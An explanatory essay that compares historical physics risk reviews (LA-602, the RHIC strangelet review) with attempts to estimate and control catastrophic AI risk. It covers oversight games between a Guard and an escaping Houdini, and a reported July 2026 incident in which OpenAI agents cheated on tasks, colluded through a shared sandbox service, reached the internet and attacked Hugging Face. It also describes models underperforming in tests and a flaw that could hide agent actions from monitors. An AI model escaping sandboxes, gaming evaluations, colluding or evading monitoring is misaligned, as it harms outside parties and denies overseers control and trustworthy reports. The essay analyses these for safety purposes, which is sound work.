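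The first version of the Brookhaven review made a similar mistake. According to Kent, it described risk limits of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ as "a comfortable margin of error". The higher limit, one in 5,000, is nearly 70 times the risk at which Compton reportedly would have stopped a wartime project. After Kent's criticism, the four physicists removed such phrases, tightened the limits, and said they were not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

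Kent's main argument starts from the multiplication in the table, where a one in 50 million chance of killing six billion people gives an average loss of 120 lives. He thinks a rational public should regard that risk as at least as bad as the certain death of 120 people, because people generally prefer a known loss to a gamble with the same average. Nobody would have authorized RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 bystanders.

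He also compared the limits with existing safety rules. Britain's radiation protection board wanted the risk from a nuclear waste site to be below one in a million a year, for accidents that would typically kill about five people. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be about a billion times worse, so a consistent limit would be 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The supernova limit is about two million times higher. If future people count equally, and ten billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, the loss is about 10¹⁷ lives and the acceptable risk falls to 10⁻²² a year.

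Alvaro De Rujula, who also led CERN's panel on the question, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. His objection is reasonable in that a limit is not an estimate, and the true risk may well be zero. A limit can be weak simply because too few similar events have occurred in nature. Kent agrees, but he answers that people who offer a limit as sufficient reassurance must be willing to proceed even if the true risk is that high. The multiplication is a way to test that reassurance, not to predict how many people will die.

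The better reply is that the physicists had other grounds for confidence. Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theory, and stressed that a gap in the Moon argument does not make a dangerous strangelet more likely. Their rough estimate of the risk, 2 × 10⁻³⁵, easily meets even Kent's strictest standard. But the estimate holds only if the theory is right, and Kent was unwilling to treat a one in a million chance of error as negligible. The two sides therefore disagreed more about how far theory alone can justify a risk to everybody than about strangelets.

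Some people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and humans might survive the impact, so the threshold is roughly one in a billion a year. Kent rejects the comparison, arguing that even though everyone dies of natural causes eventually, this would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent.

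Kent's standards would have a more serious problem if they stopped all research. He conceded that they might prove unworkable, but thought that further theoretical work before the collider started could have tightened the limits considerably. A later calculation gives him some support. Wong's *The Safety of Strangelets* reports that the Danish physicist Jes Madsen published it in November 2000, after RHIC had begun running. Madsen found that light strangelets would be extremely unstable, that heavy ones would be hard to make in a collision, and that those in between would be positively charged and therefore harmless. His result is theoretical, but it addressed the exact assumption on which the feared disaster depended, and waiting for it would have delayed the experiment by only a few months.

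### Would a secret review be more honest?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, compared LA-602 with the Brookhaven review in 2008 and preferred LA-602. He saw it as the work of curious scientists writing for other scientists. LA-602 went through the calculation, marked the weak points, and admitted at the end that some other kind of burning might be possible. The Brookhaven review opened with its conclusion and a summary for laypeople before turning to the physics. Yudkowsky called the review "a work of public relations", although he did not think the collider was dangerous.

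Yudkowsky concluded that everybody knew the answer before the review began, and he had some evidence. In 2002, Robert Jaffe told Shameer Shah, a student at MIT, that no scientist who understood the physics had ever thought the experiment posed the slightest threat. Jaffe said the committee existed to respond to public fears, and that Frank Wilczek had to serve on it "to pay the wages of his sin" because his letter had started the scare. Yudkowsky thought modern scientists could not admit any uncertain danger without losing their funding, so an honest assessment would have to be classified for fifty years.

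The contrast between the two documents is less sharp than Yudkowsky suggests. LA-602 also gives its conclusion first, stating in its abstract that no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to start in the air. Yudkowsky also quotes its closing admission as referring to a "distinct possibility", but other readers, including Kent, quote the first word as "distant".

Secrecy may not explain the remaining candour. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote thirteen months after Trinity, when it was clear that the test had not ignited the air, and an awkward sentence in a military report was unlikely to threaten anyone's funding, whereas the Brookhaven physicists wrote before their machine had started its experiments. Scientists also sometimes admit uncertainty in public. Kapusta, who had joined an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, wrote in 2008 that he did not believe it would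 end the world, "but I cannot prove it".

Openness also exposed mistakes that secrecy would have hidden. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz published the gap in the Moon argument, Kent found gaps in theirs, and the Brookhaven physicists withdrew their claims about comfortable margins. Yudkowsky's quotation from the review differs from the revised text, so he was evidently judging an earlier version that the physicists had already corrected. LA-602 received no such scrutiny while it was classified. In 2026, eighty years after Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote it, Djbinder discovered that one of its curves does not match its formula. Even after it was declassified, the report was not always available. Kent found in 2002 that Los Alamos had withdrawn it from public access, apparently because of security fears after the September 2001 attacks.

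An earlier, private review is a better test of Yudkowsky's proposal. In the 1970s some physicists speculated that the Bevalac, an accelerator at Berkeley, might create an unusually dense form of nuclear matter that could swallow the Earth within seconds. A committee met for a day and a half, agreed unanimously that this would not happen, and saw no need for special precautions. Kapusta reprints the resulting 1979 position paper, which fills one page and contains nothing like LA-602's calculations or list of weak points. Few physicists ever saw the paper, and the laboratory director's office could not find a copy when Kapusta asked.

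The committee worked in private, but it still had an interest in a favourable answer, because its members included the associate director of the laboratory's nuclear science division. It also used the Moon argument, which suited the Bevalac fairly well because the machine fired its beam at a stationary target, much as a cosmic ray hits the Moon. The argument was weaker for a collider, and outsiders could point this out only because the later review was public.

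Publication does not remove a conflict of interest either. Richard Posner, an American judge who wrote a book on catastrophic risks, objected that the members of the Brookhaven committee had strong reasons to want the experiment to go ahead. Kapusta answers that two were experimentalists and two were theorists, that they had hardly ever worked together, and that physicists enjoy attacking each other's calculations. This gives some protection against ordinary mistakes, but less against bias from a shared wish to see the collider run. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that a delay could have given an advantage to Brookhaven's rival, CERN.

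Yudkowsky later acknowledged that he had no general solution, and claimed only that a classified analysis was better than none, all else being equal. Some of his readers had pointed out that a secret report cannot help the public decide which risks are worth taking. Secrecy leaves that choice with the people who ordered the report, as in 1945.

Other proposals deal with bias without hiding the result. Posner wanted a federal board with the power to forbid dangerous experiments. The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero suggested two teams, one to assess the risk objectively and another to try to prove that the experiment was dangerous. Kent wanted society to agree on an acceptable level of risk well in advance, and experts with no stake in an experiment to debate whether it met that level. In the Brookhaven case, Kent himself did much of what Calogero's second team would do, and the review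 changed as a result. But as he understood it, the American government had authorized the collider based on the first version, and nobody asked it to reconsider.

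## Can such a chance be calculated for a new AI system?

An agreed limit on risk, such as Kent wanted, is useful only if somebody can estimate the risk. In May 2025 Max Tegmark told The Guardian that AI companies should do this before they release a superintelligent system, one that surpasses humans at every kind of mental work. He wanted them to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of the system. He said that feeling confident was not enough: "They have to calculate the percentage." He expected that a figure agreed by several companies would create the "political will" for international safety rules.

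Tegmark said he had already done a similar calculation and found a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The article gives no derivation, but it mentions a paper he wrote with three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) defines the Compton constant and proposes a way to estimate it. The paper names the constant after what it calls the "apocryphal" story about Compton, and gives his figure as 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the number in Buck's interview.

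### The model behind the number

Scalable oversight means using a weaker, trusted AI system to supervise a stronger, untrusted one. Engels and colleagues wanted to know how often this supervision would fail, because regulators set numerical limits on the risks of other dangerous technologies. American rules, for example, require the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year.

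They treated supervision as a game between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to evade it. Existing language models played both roles against each other, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The Guard's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

**p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))**

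E_G is the Guard's rating and E_H is the Houdini's. If they are equal, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins 1 game in 11, or about 9 per cent.

The first of the four games was Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them. In Debate, a judge hears two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects computer programs for hidden functions. Wargames is a role-play in which an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company and another AI model decides what happens.

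Each model also had a general rating from a website where users vote for the better of two answers. Engels and colleagues assumed that a model's skill at a game stays flat until the model is intelligent enough to play, then rises in a straight line with its general rating, and levels off once it plays perfectly. Models playing a simple counting game followed this pattern fairly well.

A large gap in intelligence need not be crossed all at once. The Guard could supervise a slightly stronger system, which, once people trusted it, could supervise the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose that skill rises by one point for each point of general rating, that the game gives a Guard a 400-point advantage over an equally intelligent Houdini, and that the final system is 400 points more intelligent than the first Guard:

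1. With one step, the system's extra intelligence cancels the Guard's advantage, and the chance of success is 50 per cent.
2. With two steps of 200 points, the Guard is 200 points ahead each time and wins 76 per cent of games. The chance of winning both is 58 per cent.
3. With three steps, the Guard wins each game 82 per cent of the time, but the chance of winning all three is only 56 per cent.

Two steps are best in this example. If the game gave the Guard no advantage, one step would be best and would succeed only 9 per cent of the time.

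Engels and colleagues did the same calculation with the lines they had fitted to their four games. Against a system 400 points above the first Guard, oversight succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in Debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. The result for Debate is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Tegmark's figure may come from the failure rates of about 90 per cent in Backdoor Code and Wargames, but the main text of the paper does not give 90 per cent as an estimate of the Compton constant.

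### Why 90 per cent is not a forecast

The 400-point gap is an assumption, because nobody knows how far ahead of the best trusted overseer the first superintelligent system would be. The chance of success generally falls as the gap grows. The calculation also extends straight-line trends beyond the models Engels and colleagues tested, assumes skill never levels off, and treats each step as independent of the others.

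The games are a further simplification. The Houdinis behaved deceptively because the researchers had told them to, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. A real system might be worse at escaping than at describing an escape. It might also be better at hiding an aim it had acquired in training than one it had just read in a prompt. The model is therefore a best estimate that could be wrong in either direction, which makes it closer to the Castle Bravo prediction than to LA-602.

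Under Ord and colleagues' formula for argument failure, such an estimate can leave the total risk very uncertain. Suppose that the games have a 1 in 10 chance of representing real oversight, and that the risk is 90 per cent if they do. The total risk could be anywhere between 9 and 99 per cent, depending on the risk if they do not.

Engels and colleagues claim less than the newspaper figure suggests. They write that their method would give an estimate of the Compton constant once someone applies it in more realistic settings. They also define the constant as the chance that people lose control, whereas the newspaper described Tegmark's 90 per cent as the chance of an existential threat. These are different because people could lose control of a system that then did limited harm.

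Other published estimates have even less basis. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists estimates ranging from 99.99 per cent, by the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Some of these estimates cover only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent, but he said that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling."

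### What LA-602 had to work with

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had a specific reaction to examine, a theory they trusted, a way to deliberately overestimate the danger, and a single ratio that would show whether the reaction could spread. The table compares each with its nearest counterpart for AI.

| What the calculation needs | Atmospheric ignition | Nearest counterpart for AI | Main difficulty |
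|---|---|---|---|
| A named mechanism | Fusion between nitrogen nuclei | Loss of control over a system with aims that nobody intended | There are several possible routes, and nobody has specified one completely |
| A trusted theory | Electrical repulsion and radiation from hot electrons | Laws that relate training to average error | They do not reliably predict particular abilities |
| A conservative bound | Every contact between nuclei counts as a reaction | The best results of existing models, or limits on physical resources | Tests can miss abilities, and new methods can break old limits |
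| One decisive ratio | Energy lost divided by energy gained | Formulas for self-improvement or for successful oversight | There is no agreed unit, and no value rules out failure |

### A mechanism somebody can examine

Teller named one reaction, so Bethe could work out whether it would happen. Axios describes several ways AI could cause a catastrophe. People might use it to make weapons. A system might evade oversight, copy itself and resist being shut down, or help build more powerful versions of itself before anyone understood them. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with such risks, described a slower route to the L.A. Times, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI. Because that would happen gradually, there is no single event whose probability anyone could calculate.

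Critics argue that "misalignment," the central idea, is too vague to examine. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* calls it incoherent because people apply the word both to a system that follows a harmful instruction and to one that ignores an instruction. Its two writers claim no expertise in AI, but they have long criticized predictions of environmental catastrophe. They want people to examine how a disaster would actually happen and the assumptions behind any precise-looking number.

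The critics offer such an explanation for an incident in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Breakthrough Journal, training had rewarded undetected cheating, and the agents were then given impossible tasks with almost unlimited computing power, weak containment and the usual safeguards switched off. This is a specific mechanism that does not require the agents to be conscious or to have wishes of their own. It also somewhat weakens the critics' own case, since a more capable system could learn to cheat in the same way. But this explanation came after the incident, whereas Teller raised his worry three years before the Trinity test.

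Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, judged in February that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently. They also wrote that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system might fail, partly because people use the same system for many purposes. The atmospheric ignition calculation had to consider only how a few elements in air would react in a fireball.

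### What training trends predict

The physicists trusted their theory of electrical repulsion because others had tested it in many settings. The best-tested regularities in AI are scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the resources that go into training it. A language model learns by predicting the next word or fragment of text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does this. As a rough rule:

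**loss ≈ a + b × C^(−k)**

C is the amount of computing power used in training, and researchers fit the constants a, b and k to smaller models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) notes that such laws have held over many orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore often predict the loss of a large model before training it.

But loss is a model's average error over a huge amount of text, while the danger depends on particular abilities, which are much harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that, more often than not, performance on a specific task follows no predictable law. Some abilities improve suddenly, some get worse as models grow, and some show no trend. A law that holds in one setting can also fail in another that looks similar. The evidence came from two existing collections of models, which might share hidden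 biases, and better methods might predict performance more accurately.

Some newer methods seem to help. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to predict a model's later test results from its earlier ones, instead of fitting one formula to every task. Its predictions of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by 1.99 per cent on average, compared with 3.56 per cent for an earlier type of scaling law, and it also worked on model families it was not trained on. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) shows that researchers can rank models on difficult tasks by checking how well each one predicts experts' solutions.

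These results are evidence against the view that abilities are unpredictable. They are less useful for a hazard that nobody has seen, because both methods need a task that someone has already thought to measure. A ranking shows which of two models is better, but not whether either could do something dangerous. The error can also average 2 per cent and still be large on the one task that matters.

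Researchers disagree about how real the sudden jumps are. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* notes that an ability that jumps on one measure may improve smoothly on another. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model has to get all of them right. If its accuracy at each step rises from 50 to 80 per cent, its chance of completing the task rises from 0.1 to 11 per cent. At 95 per cent accuracy, the chance is 60 per cent. The completion rate would stay near zero and then leap, even if accuracy at each step rose steadily.

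The smooth measure makes forecasting easier if researchers know which steps a dangerous task requires. Otherwise, they will see the leap. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which how models were used mattered more than their size. Models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A forecast based only on training would not have included that discovery.

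### How forecasts have turned out

One widely used forecast concerns the length of tasks that AI agents can finish. Bengio and colleagues report that agents could complete about 80 per cent of software tasks that take a human expert 30 minutes, and that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. After four more years at that rate, it would reach about 58 hours, or seven working days. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the more recent doubling time at 4.2 months. At that rate, the length after four years would be nearly 1,400 hours, or about eight months of full-time work, so a fairly modest change in the trend makes the forecast more than 20 times longer.

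It will also be hard to tell which forecast is right. METR, a research organization that measures these task lengths, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Both forecasts are far above that limit.

Expert judgement has not made up for the lack of a calculation. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how well AI would do on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. According to Bengio and colleagues, the experts gave even odds that AI would solve 55 per cent of its undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75 per cent by 2030. The institute later concluded, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

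Change was even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it reported a score of 62.7 per cent under comparable conditions. The March score provided almost no basis for extrapolation, because a score near zero does not show whether a model is close to succeeding or far from it.

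Estimates of AI's usefulness can also be too high. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them faster, when it had slowed them down by 19 per cent on complex tasks. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that AI progress could stall, slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate by 2030. They found little agreement among experts about which was most likely.

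### Can anyone exaggerate the danger on purpose?

A conservative bound like the one in LA-602 could work for AI if researchers knew which value was the most dangerous and could be confident that reality would not exceed it. Tests of a model's abilities do not give such a value. Success at a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might succeed with a different prompt or more computing power. Experiments have also shown that models can underperform in tests, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. A test result is therefore often only a lower limit on ability, while a conservative bound requires an upper limit. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues consider it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous.

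The risk also depends on more than a system's ability. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests hardly changed, so a limit on those scores would not have limited the harm.

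*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) takes a more promising approach. It estimates the upper boundary of existing models' performance, rather than the average, and examines whether that boundary stays stable over time. A developer could use the boundary as a cautious estimate of what a new model might do. But the boundary comes from existing models, and some of them exceed it. It resembles an estimate of nitrogen's reaction rate based on the highest values measured so far, whereas the 2 barns in LA-602 came from the size of the nuclei.

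Limits on resources might also provide a bound, because training requires chips, electricity and money, which people can count. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if computing power for the largest models keeps growing fivefold a year, it will be about 3,000 times greater by 2030. They also expect training methods to become between two and six times more efficient each year. Over five years, those gains would multiply the effect of the computing power by between 32 and nearly 7,800, for a combined increase of between about 100,000 and 24 million times. This range describes only what goes into training, and turning it into a limit on abilities would require the theory that researchers lack.

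The strongest partial bounds concern what a system could do to the world, however intelligent it was. The L.A. Times reports that some optimists argue even the most powerful AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, which would give people a chance to intervene. A 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, concluded that AI could not cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, because there are not enough usable warheads. This seems very similar to an argument in LA-602, because even if the system had the worst intentions, one necessary quantity would be too small.

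Breakthrough Journal points out that this bound omits any warheads an AI might build. The study that produced the bound also considered it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to cause extinction. A system that could take over that much industry could presumably build more warheads, so the existing stockpile would no longer be a limit. The bound also applies only to extinction, and a nuclear war could still kill hundreds of millions of people or more. It is still useful because it rules out one path to extinction under a stated condition that other people can check. A collection of such bounds could reduce the number of dangers that need investigation, although it could not show that the list of dangers was complete.

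Some researchers think mathematics rules out a complete answer. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) draws on computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot compute. No program can correctly predict, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, and the paper extends this limit to predicting whether a program will harm people. But a developer doesn't need a method that works for all programs. People use billions of programs without a proof of safety, and engineers can sometimes prove useful facts about a particular one. It remains an open question whether they could do so for a system that keeps learning and changing.

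### A ratio that would settle it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed a formula for how fast an AI system might improve itself, which is the closest AI counterpart to LA-602's safety factor:

**dI/dt = O / R**

I is the system's intelligence, and dI/dt is how fast it rises. O is "optimization power", the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. If the system does most of this work itself, O rises with I. With a constant R, intelligence would then grow exponentially. If R rose in proportion to I, intelligence would rise at a constant rate, and if R rose faster than that, growth would slow down. As in heated air, the result depends on whether the process strengthens itself faster than something else holds it back.

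Physicists could measure both energy gain and energy loss in MeV per microsecond. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) objects that Bostrom, by contrast, never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way. Without a unit for I, nobody can measure R either, so the formula describes what an intelligence explosion would mean but doesn't show whether one will happen.

People can still look for evidence about the two sides of the formula. Bengio and colleagues cite a test of AI research engineering in which AI agents did better than humans on two-hour tasks but worse on eight-hour ones. They also report a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that, within the next few years, six years of AI progress would happen in two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20 per cent, and skilled general forecasters gave 8 per cent. These are informed guesses, and they differ by more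 than a factor of two even though the event is much less extreme than an intelligence explosion.

Engels and colleagues can measure the gap between the Guard's rating and the Houdini's, but no gap makes oversight certain to succeed. A Guard with a 400-point advantage would still lose 1 game in 11. It would need an advantage of about 2,200 points to have only a three-in-a-million chance of losing. In LA-602, by contrast, a safety factor above 1 means that the reaction dies out every time.

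Developers would also face the danger more than once. If each new system carries a probability p of permanent loss of control, and a new one arrives after every interval τ, Engels and colleagues calculate the time after which people have an even chance of still being in control:

**half-life = τ × log(½) / log(1 − p)**

With p at 90 per cent, the half-life is less than a third of one interval. With p at 10 per cent, it is about six and a half intervals, and a half-life of 1,000 intervals requires p to be below about 0.07 per cent. The formula assumes that p stays the same, which is unlikely if each system is more capable than the last or if people get better at supervising them. The air at every later nuclear test was the same mixture of gases as at Trinity, so the physicists could reuse most of their calculation for a larger bomb, but an AI developer might have to start again with each new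 system.

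## What can AI developers do when they have no such calculation?

AI developers cannot yet compare what drives a system towards disaster with what holds it back, as LA-602 did for hot air. Instead, they test for dangerous abilities, assume the worst when a test is unclear, write down their argument for safety, let outsiders look for mistakes, and sometimes stop training. These measures mostly address known dangers of uncertain size, and do less about routes to disaster that the developer has left out of the argument.

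| Measure | Does it guard against an unmeasured quantity? | Does it guard against an omitted mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Partly, because a test can miss an ability | No |
| Precautionary classification | Yes, if the safeguards suit the worst plausible case | No |
| Safety cases | Only as well as the evidence in them | Only if a reviewer thinks of it |
| Outside evaluators | Partly, if they can repeat the measurements | Sometimes, because they may notice what insiders missed |
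| Pauses | Not alone, but they give time to measure | Not alone, but they give time to search |

### What OpenAI had assumed in July 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was measuring how well several of its models could break into software when its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that OpenAI had tested beforehand. OpenAI expected the agents to stay off the internet and not to communicate with one another. It left out many of the safeguards in its public products and did not run the automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on training runs and internal use, which it considered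 the riskiest activities.

The sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages. Agents exploited flaws in it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and agents ran their own code on dozens of its servers.

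Many of these agents had tasks they could not do. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board. METR found that some tasks in the test were impossible. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had found it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring. The attack gained them nothing because OpenAI's version of the program made no such check.

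OpenAI's precautions had not accounted for cooperation between agents. METR concluded that the agents achieved some things together that none could have achieved alone, often because some of them risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Even a generous estimate of what one agent could do would therefore have missed part of the danger. OpenAI also did not know how good its models were at finding undiscovered security flaws, and was running the test partly to find out.

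Konopinski and his colleagues could exaggerate nitrogen's reaction rate on paper without heating any air, but a developer usually has to run a model to learn what it can do. Häggström (2025) raises this objection to safety tests in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. A test "before release" still uses the model inside the company, before anyone knows whether that is safe.

### Testing, and assuming the worst

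Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tests a model against capability thresholds to decide which safeguards it needs. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, the company does not release it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. According to Häggström, the first version, from 2023, covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and a model's ability to act on its own. A model's overall rating was its highest in any of these areas.

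Developers know that a model may fail a test it could have passed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that they therefore design tests to draw out a model's full capabilities. Häggström nevertheless considers the method circular, because the results are trustworthy only if the model is unable or unwilling to deceive its testers, and nobody has established that beforehand. He concludes that the procedure is "strictly speaking, useless". This conclusion goes too far, because a test that a deceptive model could pass can still catch a dangerous model that does not hide its abilities. The July evaluation revealed what OpenAI's agents could do, although Hugging Face suffered much of the harm.

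OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, was also meant to address omitted mechanisms. In it, the company promised to keep "seeking out unknown-unknowns", meaning categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified, though it cannot show by searching that it has found them all.

When the evidence is inconclusive, a developer can act as though the danger is real. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have Critical cyber abilities. OpenAI applied its strictest security requirements without waiting for proof, and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Many experiments with Astra stopped until the company could move them to more secure systems. The monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

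Like LA-602, this policy errs toward overestimating the danger, but it sets no upper limit on that danger, because the highest category, "Critical," covers every level of ability above its threshold. Safeguards that can contain a model just past that threshold might fail against a much more capable one. The classification also does not protect against dangers outside the listed areas.

### Writing the argument down

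In a safety case, the developer has to explain why its precautions are enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. LA-602 had some of the same elements, since it stated a claim, the evidence for it, and the assumptions that might be wrong.

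In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies write a safety case earlier, before they begin reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for successful results, on their most advanced models. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the training. Those in charge of the training would be accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. A training run would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time.

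A written argument can expose an omitted mechanism because it shows reviewers what the developer assumes. In a safety case for the July test, OpenAI would have had to claim that the agents could not communicate, and a reviewer might have asked which services they shared. However, OpenAI could have cited its earlier tests of the sandbox, and that might have satisfied the reviewers.

Extra reviewers, like extra arguments, help most when their mistakes are independent. The reviewers in OpenAI's proposal would all work for the company that wanted to train the model.

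OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It also uses several layers of protection and no longer relies on sandboxes alone. These layers can help when an analysis has omitted a mechanism, because a monitor may notice forbidden behaviour even if nobody predicted how the model would manage it.

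OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitoring, so the result is not independent evidence, and an unfamiliar attack would be a harder test.

### Letting outsiders look

Adrian Kent could find gaps in the safety argument for the Brookhaven collider because the physicists had published it. By contrast, METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's permission to investigate the July attack. Their three researchers spent six days at the company. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and kept the right to remove non-public information. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs.

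METR and Redwood received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done. The records were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR also says that while editing the report it worried that companies might stop inviting investigators after serious incidents. It stands by its conclusions, but a physicist criticizing a published paper would not have had to worry about being invited back.

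Outsiders have nevertheless found weaknesses that OpenAI had missed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a separate review in which METR and Redwood discovered several in the company's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, so a safety argument that relied on monitoring would have omitted a way around it. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

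METR wants more access in future. It thinks independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved, and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Stopping for a while

Developers learn about a danger during a pause only if they use the time to investigate. After the July attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. On 20 September, a different research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models.

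During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that the models now train without access to the live internet, using a large stored collection of web pages instead.

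Cutting the connection also guards against flaws that OpenAI has not found, because an agent cannot attack an outside company online without some route to it. But the isolation has to be complete, and an OpenAI security engineer had explained in September why this is difficult. Training requires many different tools, and thousands of researchers build and change the environments where it takes place. Any of these researchers could make another configuration error.

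About ten days was long enough to find and repair weaknesses in the sandboxes, but not to establish that the models would behave well if they got out. OpenAI acknowledged in November that during research it still could not fully rely on alignment (models behaving as people intend) to prevent harm.

### One test or many

Trinity showed that later bombs of its kind would not ignite the atmosphere. A safe AI release provides weaker evidence about the next model, which may have abilities that earlier ones lacked.

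Häggström warns that even a low limit on risk can become dangerous if developers apply it to every release. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of human extinction a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. He puts his own at 2 per cent for AI development as a whole. If each release carried a separate 2 per cent risk, the chance of survival would fall below one half after 35 releases, and several competing companies could reach that number quickly.

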